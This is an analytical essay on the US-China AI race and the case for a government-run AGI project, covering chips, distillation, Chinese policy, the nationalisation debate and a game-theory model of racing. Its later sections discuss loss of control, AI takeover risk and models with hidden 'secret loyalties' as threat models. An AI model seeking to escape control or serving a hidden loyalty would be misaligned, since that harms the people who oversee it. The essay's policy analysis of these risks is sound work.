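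China's position looks better when measured by chip counts. *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge*, Chan's 2026 testimony to the Select Committee, reports that Chinese suppliers had 41% of their home market for AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held 90% or more before 2023. Huawei planned to make 750,000 of its newest Ascend chips in 2026, and its rival Cambricon planned to make 500,000 chips. But these chips are weaker than Nvidia's. Chinese factories also cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so they use older ones and expose each layer several times, which ruins more chips and raises the cost of the rest. China can therefore replace Nvidia at home while its share of the world's new compute shrinks.

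### Investment and adoption

The four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025 and their Chinese counterparts less than $40 billion, according to research for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission cited in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). Chan reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, whereas Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion over three years. These sums are mostly for data centres and equipment. Stanford's figure of $285.9 billion for American private investment in AI instead measures the money investors put into companies. It leaves out state money, so it is a poor basis for comparing the US with China.

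China does better in adoption, at least abroad. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading site for open models over the past year, according to the House committees, and the best American open-weight model came tenth in a recent ranking, behind six Chinese ones. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen to handle about 80,000 customer interactions a day. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) reports that Xiaomi, best known for phones, released its first MiMo model in 2025 and within a year accounted for nearly a fifth of the text passing through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

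However, one download may serve millions of people or be deleted the same afternoon, and OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around for cheap models. Download figures also leave out most customers of closed models, who don't download anything. Chinese firms are well behind on revenue. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. But revenue understates Chinese use too, since many people use the models for free.

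### What DeepSeek's R1 showed

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. Anyone could download its weights. The company claimed that training cost only $6 million (Fortune, 2026). American technology shares lost about $1 trillion in value.

The $6 million covers only the rental price of chips for the final training run of V3, the model underlying R1, and excludes earlier research and experiments, according to DeepSeek's technical report on V3. DeepSeek also had more resources than the figure suggests. It grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that reportedly still managed $8 billion (Fortune, 2025). High-Flyer already had Firefly, a powerful computing cluster suited to AI training, according to CyberScoop's coverage of an earlier House report.

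R1 showed that a Chinese lab with limited compute could get near the frontier through good engineering. Chan describes some of the methods, including a "mixture of experts", which saves computation by using only part of the model on each piece of text, and quantisation, which saves memory by storing the model's numbers less precisely. But American labs can use these methods too, and a company with ten times the chips can apply the same savings across all its chips, so R1 did not show that compute had stopped mattering.

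R1 is also poor evidence of a state plan. The House report noted that DeepSeek belonged to a state-sponsored technology corridor in Hangzhou and had ties to state-linked organisations such as Zhejiang Lab. These links suggest local support, but they are common among Chinese technology firms and do not show that Beijing ordered the model. R1's release seems to have influenced other companies more than any directive did. Zhipu kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, a product director there, told ChinaTalk that R1 changed the leadership's mind because it showed that a company could become famous by giving a model away and still earn money from related services.

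### How much distillation explains

Some of this progress came from American models. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative advocacy group, quotes the House Select Committee's 2025 conclusion that DeepSeek had "highly likely" used unlawful distillation to build R1 and V3. The institute adds that the model often introduced itself as ChatGPT. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model could also learn to do that from the large amount of ChatGPT-written text on the web.

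Anthropic has attributed over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to at least three Chinese developers. On September 8, 2026, three US agencies (the NSA, CISA and the FBI) assessed that six leading Chinese developers had run distillation campaigns on an industrial scale, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The House committees conclude that "much" of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help by selling training data to Chinese labs.

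None of this evidence yields a percentage. If each exchange contained 5,000 words or word fragments, 16 million exchanges would total about 80 billion, far fewer than the trillions used in a large model's initial training. But good examples of reasoning and coding improve a model far more per word than ordinary web pages do, and Anthropic could count only the accounts it detected. Chan, who wants the campaigns stopped, told Congress that distillation improves models only to a limited extent. He pointed to published Chinese innovations that American researchers recognise.

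Both sides may be partly right, because distillation helps a lab follow more than it helps it lead. A student model can quickly learn what its teacher does well, but it has less to learn where no teacher is ahead. Distillation might therefore explain why the lag stays at several months, but not how K3 came first at web interfaces. The crackdown offers a rough test. If American labs block most distillation and the lag grows to the nine months Ahmed mentions, distillation was probably important, although tighter chip supplies could also widen the lag.

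### How the Chinese state backs AI

China's national policy concentrates on applying AI. According to Chan, the 2017 development plan and the 2025 AI+ Initiative aim to put AI into manufacturing, healthcare, drug discovery, scientific research, education and government services. The current Five-Year Plan makes "embodied AI", meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world, a major priority. It also calls for "extraordinary measures" to get around American export controls, especially in chips.

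The largest sum in Chan's testimony is a $138 billion national guidance fund for venture capital. A guidance fund puts state money into companies or other funds to attract private investors. Embodied AI is one of this fund's main targets, but the fund also covers other advanced technology, so the $138 billion is not a budget for AI, let alone AGI. Comparing it with the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026 would also be misleading, because a fund invests over many years.

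Some state money goes to developers of frontier models. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported in May that the state-backed "Big Fund", which normally invests in chips, would join Alibaba and Tencent in leading a DeepSeek funding round. But The Low Down reported that the founder, Liang Wenfeng, supplied 40% of the round's 50 billion yuan himself. The House report has an annex on the state support that helps leading developers survive their losses, but its foreword gives no total for it.

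Some western and northern provinces also offer data centres cheap electricity, and Chan mentions local governments that help set up laboratories where people operate robots by hand to produce training data. The value of a power discount depends on how much electricity a company uses, so this support is especially hard to add up.

The companies that receive all this compete fiercely with each other. Gul counts dozens of Chinese firms with competitive models, compared with only three companies at the frontier in the United States. The Chinese firms include Z.ai, which began at Tsinghua University, and the food-delivery company Meituan, which entered in June 2026 with LongCat 2.0, a model trained entirely on Chinese chips. They also differ on whether to release their models. Cheung and Wang note that ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, while Alibaba publishes most Qwen models but held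 back Qwen 3 Max. Gul sees this variety as a strength, since no single company's failure would take China out of the race. But having so many firms also spreads scarce chips among them, which a government in a hurry to build AGI would presumably want to avoid.

### Two readings of Beijing's aims

Chan argues that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology to strengthen many industries, and are not aiming for AGI. He says China is running several races, in efficiency, adoption and physical machines, partly by choice and partly because it lacks chips and capital. He told Congress that the United States would have the decisive advantage "if everything boiled down to compute and the race to AGI". Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* makes the same argument, but Chan works at Brookings, so it adds little independent support.

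The House committees see a more hostile plan. Their report of November 2026, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, has five findings:

1. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of that use is hard to track.
2. Low cost, easy customisation and near-frontier performance drive adoption, and the United States has no comparable open alternative.
3. Much of China's progress depends on abilities extracted from American models.
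4. Releasing open weights is a deliberate Chinese strategy to make the world dependent, and the stage of charging for them has begun.
5. The risks are growing as the models become more capable and behave in ways that ordinary tests may miss.

For the fourth finding, the committees cite a State Council instruction to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence". They also quote researchers at a state academy who describe the approach as combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Cheung and Wang found a similar argument by Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, that countries using Chinese models will naturally accept the technical standards that come with them. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares this with Huawei's telecoms approach of profiting from everything built around a cheap product.

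These passages show that some people in the Chinese system see dependence or influence as part of the approach, but not that this explains the companies' decisions. Li Zixuan of Zhipu had a simpler reason for publishing weights: Americans would not trust a Chinese company's paid online service. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) finds several motives that reinforce each other, including lower training costs, prestige and a wish to undercut the American labs' revenue. Open weights also help Chinese chipmakers, who can adapt their hardware to a published model.

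Beijing's intentions may matter less for the practical risk. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) argues that widespread use of Chinese models gives the Communist Party leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". The evidence of lock-in is mixed so far. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one embedded Chinese model could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. Beijing cannot switch off a model that already runs on an American server, although a company that wants the next version may have to accept a new licence. The evidence is also narrow, because the committees studied only three companies. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees relied partly on classified briefings, which outsiders cannot check.

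The two readings disagree less about AGI than their tone suggests. China could seek market share and influence by making foreigners dependent on its cheap models without trying to build AGI. The House chairmen themselves write that America is "racing to build 'Super Intelligence'" while Beijing uses stolen intelligence to close the gap. If they are right, Washington has good reason to scrutinise Chinese models and fund open American ones, but it does not follow that China is racing for a decisive advantage. China lets its companies publish their best work, which a government expecting such an advantage would be unlikely to do.

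China might publish its models' weights while it is behind. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that doing so carries little risk for China, because few people have enough compute to use the largest models dangerously and the United States already has better ones. That reasoning would no longer hold if China took the lead.

### What Chinese leaders and developers say

Some Chinese developers do want AGI. High-Flyer announced in April 2023 that it would "explore the essence of AGI", and DeepSeek began a month later. Liang told investors in 2026 that AGI research would come before profit, according to TMTPost. Chan notes that Alibaba also talks about AGI.

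Liang seems less confident about winning. In a purported transcript of his meeting with investors, which spread online in July, he says that China has 5% as much compute as America and is two years behind as a result. According to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, he also said that the largest models activate about 800 billion parameters, against tens of billions for China's most advanced, and that DeepSeek could not afford to train one that size even if it spent all its new funding on compute. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reported that DeepSeek had suspended its next funding round, but Bloomberg had not verified the transcript at that point. Liang also had an incentive to stress the gap, since he was asking for money to buy chips. But Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, had said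 publicly in January that the gap with American models might not have narrowed at all.

Xi Jinping's public position is ambiguous. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, a day after K3's release, he urged his audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source" but also warned about how AI is advancing. Officials were already considering limits. The Ministry of Commerce had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss restricting the most advanced models, according to a July 7 Reuters report that Cheung and Wang cite. In May, law professor Chen Bing had proposed three tiers of regulation at a Supreme People's Court roundtable. Developers would register basic models with the state, frontier models would face security reviews and export controls, and models vital to national security would mostly stay closed.

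Companies have become more cautious too. In August Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to strengthen safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Fedasiuk expects that the most powerful Chinese models will not remain free to download (*The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, 2026). Webster points out that observers have predicted such a closure since R1, yet the open releases have continued (*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, 2026).

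### What would show that China had begun a government-run project

Closing the best models would not be enough, because OpenAI and Anthropic keep theirs closed for commercial and safety reasons. More subsidies would not be enough either, because China subsidizes many industries.

China's chip programme, which Chan calls "Manhattan Project-like", better shows how the state acts when it considers a technology urgent. Huawei coordinates a network of factories and equipment makers, and the government supports firms trying to replace each foreign machine. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the extreme ultraviolet machine that China cannot buy. The programme's goal is specific enough for outsiders to track its progress.

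An equivalent effort for AGI would probably mean taking chips from competing companies and putting them in one place under state command. Leading researchers from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu might move to a single organisation, stop publishing and lose the freedom to travel. Planning documents might set a goal for general AI in terms of human ability, with a budget and a responsible official. Any one of these signs could have another explanation, but several at once would be strong evidence of such an effort, especially if chips disappeared from the companies' own data centres.

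Nothing like this is publicly known as of December 2026. DeepSeek has been looking for investors, dozens of firms are dividing up the chips, and the state's most concentrated effort is in making more of them. A secret project could hide its researchers, its budget, and perhaps its early experiments. A cluster big enough to overtake the American labs would be harder to hide, because it would need a large part of China's known chips and a lot of electricity.

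## Whether a government-run project would do better than private companies

The third premise of the case for a government-run project is that companies cannot do the job alone. A list of their failings is not enough to support it, because a government can help or force companies to do better without replacing them. It can set security standards, share intelligence, speed up permits and inspect models. Supporters therefore need to show that a government-run project would do better than well-regulated companies, not just better than companies left to themselves.

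### Protecting models from theft

Aschenbrenner thought security alone might justify a government-run project, and security is probably where the state has the most to offer. Anyone who steals a model's weights gets the result of a very expensive training run for almost nothing.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is the fullest comparison of one project with several. It argues that, other things being equal, a single project would probably be harder to steal from, because it would have fewer systems to defend, more money to defend them with and closer help from government agencies. But a national project could also provoke more serious attacks, and earlier, before its defences were ready. If it grew large enough, it might have more staff and buildings to infiltrate than several smaller projects combined. The government could also protect private labs directly,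 or make them meet a very high security standard.

Forethought concludes that centralising would probably do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the resources and motive to keep trying. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's argument, which is mainly about China. However, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) ranks a national project as more secure than one shared among allies, and both as more secure than a company. The ranking is plausible given how companies operate now, but strict government standards could narrow the difference.

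When all the best work is in one place, one well-placed spy can take most of it. The Manhattan Project had isolated sites and military security, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, still passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in August 1949.

### Pooling chips and finding power

A government could put most of the country's AI chips to work on one model, which no single company can do. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimated that such a project could finish a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027. That is about 500 times as many operations as the largest run when the paper was written, and 400 times as many as were used to train Grok 4.

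Berg and Ho reached this figure in two ways. They first calculated how much computing $244 billion a year would buy over three years, which gave a 100-day run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. Then they projected Nvidia's sales and the American share of them, which gave about 27 million H100-equivalents and a run of 3 × 10²⁹. In the second method, much of the increase comes from chips that American companies were going to buy anyway. Pooling alone would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five, which they estimate is worth about a year of progress in scaling.

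A one-year gain would be large, since the best Chinese models are four to eight months behind, but a year's worth of extra compute might not produce a year's worth of extra ability. Very large training runs need smaller trial runs first, and these take time however many chips are available. A war over Taiwan could also cut off the supply of chips just when Washington most wanted the project. The chips used for the run could not serve customers while it lasted, so the companies would lose income and their customers would lose access to AI.

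The run would need about 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption of 5.7. Power plants even half that size have usually taken around five years to build. Berg and Ho think the project could get enough power by claiming capacity that is already on the way, since developers had planned 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired generation for 2027. The Defense Production Act, the 1950 law behind the Commission's proposed DX rating, could give the project priority. Faster permits would also help, but the government could speed them up without running a project.

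### What a Manhattan Project budget would buy today

The atomic bomb project cost about $2.2 billion over five fiscal years and took 0.4% of US economic output in its most expensive year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. Berg and Ho put 0.4% of GDP at about $122 billion in mid-2025. The economy has grown since then, at annual rates after inflation of 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.3% in the third, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Adding a generous 10% for growth and inflation raises the $122 billion to about $134 billion.

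Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, as Fortune reported in October in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. Together that is about $740 billion, or more than 2% of GDP, which is five and a half to six times the Manhattan Project's peak share of the economy.

The comparison somewhat overstates the companies' advantage, because their figures include warehouses and ordinary computing, and each company builds for itself, whereas all of the Manhattan Project's money went towards one weapon. But even if only a third of the $740 billion went to AI, that amount would still be nearly twice the scaled-up Manhattan budget.

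So the companies are not short of money by the standard of 1945. A federal programme on that scale would add less than a fifth to what these four already plan to spend, and it would bid for the same chips. The state would mainly contribute its legal power to pool what the companies have. The companies could run short of money if investors lost patience. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at five large technology companies, these four and Oracle, would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. A company can keep that up only while someone is willing to lend to it or buy its shares.

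### Commercial pressure and political pressure

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders point out that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic feared what companies like Google and Meta would do with AI, and presented themselves as the people to trust with it. In their view, the same market incentives then came to drive both labs. A public project would not have to release a model early to win customers or please investors, so in principle it could do more testing first.

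Forethought agrees that a single project would reduce racing among Western developers, but perhaps not by much, because teams inside the project might compete and regulation could limit racing between separate companies. Competition can also help safety, because companies have reasons to scrutinise each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

A government project would also be under political pressure. If Congress had funded it to beat China, officials would find it hard to announce the six-month pause that Aschenbrenner's plan depends on, even with a comfortable lead. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, which sets out precautions for such a project, warns that a careless and insecure one could damage national security more than the present arrangement does.

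### Competition, delay and staff

Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, argues that societies find out which ideas work through competition. Some of today's leading AI companies were unknown a few years ago, and an official choosing a national champion then might easily have missed them. He also cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and prices. It protected the established airlines so reliably that Alfred Kahn, the economist President Carter chose to run it, concluded that the only solution was to abolish it.

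The airline case is good evidence about prices and new entrants, but it offers little evidence about the theft of model weights, which competition does not prevent. A single project can also pursue more than one approach. The Manhattan Project's leaders did not know which of two bomb fuels would work, so they pursued both, enriching uranium at Oak Ridge and making plutonium at Hanford. Managers of an AI project can do the same if they are willing to fund some approaches that fail.

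Delay may be the more serious problem. The record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate it more than triples in a year. If officials specified a cluster as large as the current record holder and then took a year to award the contract, the cluster would have less than a third of the new record capacity. The priority powers in the Defense Production Act help with deliveries, but they don't shorten the time officials take to decide what to order.

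The economist Tyler Cowen makes a related argument about talent. *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* (2026), TBPN Digest's summary of one of his columns, presents the objection to nationalisation as organisational rather than ideological. Private companies built the strongest models, even in China, where the state is far more involved in the economy. The American government would have to keep the people who built its companies' models or replace them. Nobody knows how many would accept the restrictions that Aschenbrenner has in mind. Some might prefer public service to working for a company they distrust, while others would go to a start-up or abroad.

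### The comparison with the bomb

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), Rebecca Gibbons finds comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons throughout official rhetoric. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, a few months after the Commission's recommendation. Gibbons accepts that the comparison conveys the danger, but she thinks it has misdirected policy. She wants to give the government time to deal with the threats from advanced AI.

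One difference she stresses between nuclear weapons and AI is how they cause harm. If a president launches a nuclear weapon, millions may die within half an hour, while the harm from a model that an AI company releases comes later, through what other people do with it. The army could keep the bomb in a guarded building and still get its full military value, but a government that locked up its best AI would lose most of the technology's economic value. It would also need separate rules for the slightly weaker models that everyone else was using.

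In 2009, the Congressional Research Service compared the Manhattan and Apollo programmes with federal energy research. It was writing for a debate about energy, but its criteria also apply well to AI. It found that the two programmes each had a single clear goal and that the government was the customer. Federal energy research had several conflicting goals and had to produce things that private buyers wanted. One result was the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which backed large projects that industry thought too risky and closed in 1986 after oil prices fell.

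AI meant for companies and households looks more like energy than like the atomic bomb. A secret system for breaking codes or designing weapons looks more like the bomb, so the analogy works better for an advocate who wants only that. Even so, the scientists in New Mexico knew in July 1945 that their device worked, because it exploded. AGI has no agreed test of that kind, so its managers could declare success too early or go on spending indefinitely. The budget is also a concern, since the bomb cost roughly fifteen times the original estimate of about $148 million.

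Secrecy made the overspending easier. The Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking questions or visiting the sites. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a blank cheque while remaining "completely in the dark", a phrase the Congressional Research Service attributes to Leslie Groves, the general who ran the project, and other experts. A modern project could hardly hide its existence, because it would have to take over famous companies and enormous data centres, but it could easily hide what legislators would most need to know, which is what its models could do.

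The Manhattan Project's founders also misjudged their rival. They feared a German bomb, but Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022). Armaments minister Albert Speer and the German physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers elsewhere. Roosevelt gave his final approval for building a bomb that December, six months after Hitler's decision.

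Roosevelt could not have known this, and a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been so terrible that even a small chance of it justified a great deal. Advocates of an AGI project can make the same argument about China. But the American project continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and its spending peaked in fiscal year 1946, which began that July. The United States first used the bomb against Japan, which had not been the reason for building it. Anyone who proposes a similar programme as insurance against China should say on what evidence it would end and who would have the authority to end it.

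### One Western project or several

Forethought's researchers think centralising Western AGI development would be "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power, but they are very uncertain. They argue that no one should be very confident that centralising would be good. They do not expect it to reduce the risk of AI takeover much, because China would probably speed up in response, and they think regulators could control the worst effects of competition between Western companies.

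Several things could reverse this judgement. Private labs might prove impossible to secure, or regulation might fail, which is quite possible in such a young field. China might have too few chips to respond, in which case pooling would lengthen the American lead and leave more time for safety work. The judgement also depends on one's estimate of the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI. Forethought's researchers put it below 10%, lower than many others do. Someone who puts it at 50% could accept much more concentration of power in return for a modest reduction in that risk.

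Some advocates say centralisation is coming anyway, so it makes sense to design it well now. Rising training costs do favour fewer projects. But if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two developers could split the revenue and both make a profit. Governments can also get involved through defence contracts and partnerships while several projects continue.

Forethought thinks the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. In its restrained version of a single project, the government would do only the initial training and the safety tests, and would share models close to the best with many companies to adapt and sell. In a well-run system of several projects, a central body would have to approve any attempt to train a much more capable model. The two designs are similar in that the state controls the most dangerous step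 and private companies serve customers.

### Who would control superintelligence in a democracy

A president who wanted to stay in power illegally would need soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate. Any of them can refuse, and this protects a democracy even when its laws fail. A superintelligence that answered to one small group could do much of these people's work, and it would have no conscience unless someone had successfully given it one.

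A single project makes this easier in several ways. It would have no competitor with similar systems and no commercial reason to sell its best ones to anyone else. Few outside experts would be able to spot a secret loyalty, which is a model's hidden tendency to serve a particular person or group. The project would also be closely tied to the president. Its founders could build in checks and balances, but Forethought has seen no plan robust enough to stop a very powerful project from ignoring them. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the extreme case, in which the first project to build AGI becomes a world government in practice without anyone having planned it.

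Private ownership concentrates power too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that only five companies control the foundation models that more and more of daily life depends on, and that more data leads to better models, which attract more users, who supply more data. Gibbons compares the heads of the labs to the American president, who can order a nuclear strike alone. Most Americans polled are uncomfortable with the president having that authority, and some members of Congress have proposed limiting it. Voters did not elect the heads of the labs and cannot remove them.

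But the two kinds of concentration have different effects. When several companies exist under a government, they can expose one another, the government can restrain them, and they can sometimes refuse the government. Anthropic refused in early 2026, when it kept its conditions on the Pentagon's use of Claude. During that dispute, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act. A government laboratory would have had no such conditions to defend. Having a private company decide what the military could do with AI is uncomfortable, and it would be better for Congress to decide. Still, the dispute became public because the company and the government were separate.

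That advantage disappears if one company gets far ahead of the others. Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models close to its best, or to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute. Either rule would limit the company's lead without centralizing AI development.

### Control by degrees and the nationalisation dispute of 2026

"Soft nationalisation" has two meanings, and people who oppose one may be happy with the other. The Cairo Review used it to mean control without ownership, while Thierer uses it to mean shareholdings and profit-sharing deals. Under the first meaning, a government can gain a lot of control without buying a company. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* describes how a government could buy or reserve so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, which would effectively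 ban private competitors.

If the government takes control of the companies gradually rather than seizing them, officials can see how one step works before they try the next, but nobody votes on the whole arrangement. Small stakes can also give the government more influence than their size suggests. According to R Street, the Trump administration has acquired shares or special voting rights in a dozen companies, and it used its position in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open. The government might put similar pressure on an AI company to influence its models' output about the president.

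Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the largest AI companies. He argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI draws on the collective knowledge of humanity, so the wealth it creates should benefit everyone. His bill would put the shares in a sovereign wealth fund. Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* that it would also let the government block company decisions that could harm Americans. President Trump said in June that he and Sanders were not "that far apart" on some economic questions, a remark that the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* quotes with alarm.

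The 5% stake OpenAI has discussed giving the government would be worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* describes the stake as a payment to a president who might otherwise attack the company, rather than as a dividend for the public, though it could be both.

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that the government should use the Defense Production Act to take the AI companies without paying their owners. He rejects the example of France, which compensated owners generously in the 1980s, and treats the matter as a question of sovereignty. Some of his evidence is weaker than he makes it sound. A draft bill backed by Anthropic would let regulators block a model expected to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and Ackerman describes it as if it permitted killing fewer.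 A threshold for blocking a release does not permit smaller harms, though it is fair to worry when a company helps write the rule that will restrain it.

Ackerman's legal route also looks doubtful. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, and in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel mills without authority from Congress. His stronger point is that people outside the labs cannot tell whether insiders' alarming forecasts are honest or meant to raise share prices. Inspectors with access to the models could check this without the government owning the labs.

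The left is divided too. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues for going further than Sanders, and suggests that executives who predict mass unemployment can hardly call public ownership unfair. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) replies that employers want AI to make labour cheaper, and that public ownership would not change this. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objects to the companies' appeals to the Manhattan Project, because past support for national monopolies has not reliably made countries competitive.

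David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser, blames the chief executives for the demand. He says they advertised the dangers of AI, including huge job losses, without explaining its benefits, and that "the chickens are coming home to roost". He says he could "almost support" Sanders's plan as a tax on their stupidity. But he warns that nationalisation would speed up a fusion of companies and government, and that a central government AI could watch citizens, rewrite history and make benefits conditional on approved behaviour. He argues that America would not have won if it beat China but ended up with a Chinese-style social credit system. Cowen makes a similar point about foreign policy in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026). He thinks the biggest risk is that the government with the most powerful AI "becomes the bad guy itself", and cites the Vietnam War as a reason not to exempt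 the United States.

Hardly anyone in this dispute argues that nationalisation would help the United States build AGI before China. Someone could agree with Sanders or Ackerman and still think that a government laboratory would be slower than the companies, so public support for their proposals is not evidence for the Commission's. Sam Altman comes closer to the original argument. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reports him saying that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project". Futurism quotes him as adding that nationalisation does not seem very likely on the current trajectory.

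## Why a race could leave both countries worse off

Even if the United States could reach superintelligence before China, racing would make sense only if it left the country better off than mutual restraint would. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that it would not. They grant the main assumptions of those who want to race, namely that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage, and that governments are rational, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence could do. They argue that anyone who accepts these assumptions has good reason to fear the race itself.

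Rivals might attack a state's superintelligence project before it was finished, and the few people in charge of the system might use it against their own democracy. The state might also lose control of the system. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is in general, but they argue that it would be both worse and more likely if superintelligence did bring a decisive advantage.

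If AI could give one country a decisive military advantage, losing control of it would be more dangerous, because a system able to defeat every other army could also defeat the army of the state that built it. Losing control would also be more likely, because a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap in AI capabilities. If AI improved gradually, rivals would see the danger coming and catch up, steal the technology or intervene. A sudden leap, perhaps after AI systems had taken over AI research, would leave very little time to learn how to control each new system. Racing would also draw people and chips away from research on control.

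The point about severity is hard to dispute, but the one about likelihood is weaker. Nobody knows how much time safety work needs, and a leader might still pull away gradually if its rivals reacted slowly, which Katzke and Futerman consider possible but unlikely.

### From a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma

Whether a rational state should race despite this danger depends partly on what it expects its rival to do. Game theory is the mathematical study of such choices. Suppose the United States and China each choose between restraint and racing without knowing the other's choice. In this table of invented payoffs, the American result comes first and higher numbers are better.

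| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, and China faces the same choice. So both race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both held back, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises alone don't solve it, because each side gains by breaking its promise whatever the other does.

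The payoff of 4 assumes that the winner can control what it has built. If winning instead carries a probability *q* of loss of control, which is worth −6, the expected payoff from racing alone is 4(1 − *q*) − 6*q*, or 4 − 10*q*. When *q* is 0.2, that is 2, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint. Restraint is then the best response to restraint, but racing is still the best response to racing. This game, known as a trust dilemma, therefore has two Nash equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

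Whether the United States should now restrain itself or race depends on the probability *p* that China will restrain itself. Restraint has an expected value of 3*p*, and racing has an expected value of 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is better when 3*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, or when *p* is above one half. The same calculation for other values of *q* gives a threshold of 1/(10*q*).

| Believed chance of losing control | Racing alone pays | Restraint is better if the chance that the other side restrains itself is above |
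|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5 | No chance is high enough |
| 10% | 3 | No chance is high enough |
| 15% | 2.5 | 67% |
| 20% | 2 | 50% |
| 30% | 1 | 33% |
| 50% | −1 | 20% |

When *q* is below 10%, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, and restraint is never the better choice, however much the two countries trust each other. The 10% figure comes from the invented payoffs, but a threshold exists whenever losing control is worse than mutual restraint. Two advisers could therefore agree about China, the value of winning and how bad a catastrophe would be, but give opposite advice because one puts *q* at 5% and the other at 30%.

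Katzke and Futerman use payoffs that favour restraint more strongly. Each country gets 10 if both show restraint, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only the other races. With these numbers, a country does better on average by showing restraint if the chance that the other will do the same is above about 11%. But the large gap between 10 and 2 reflects their view of the dangers and is not evidence for it.

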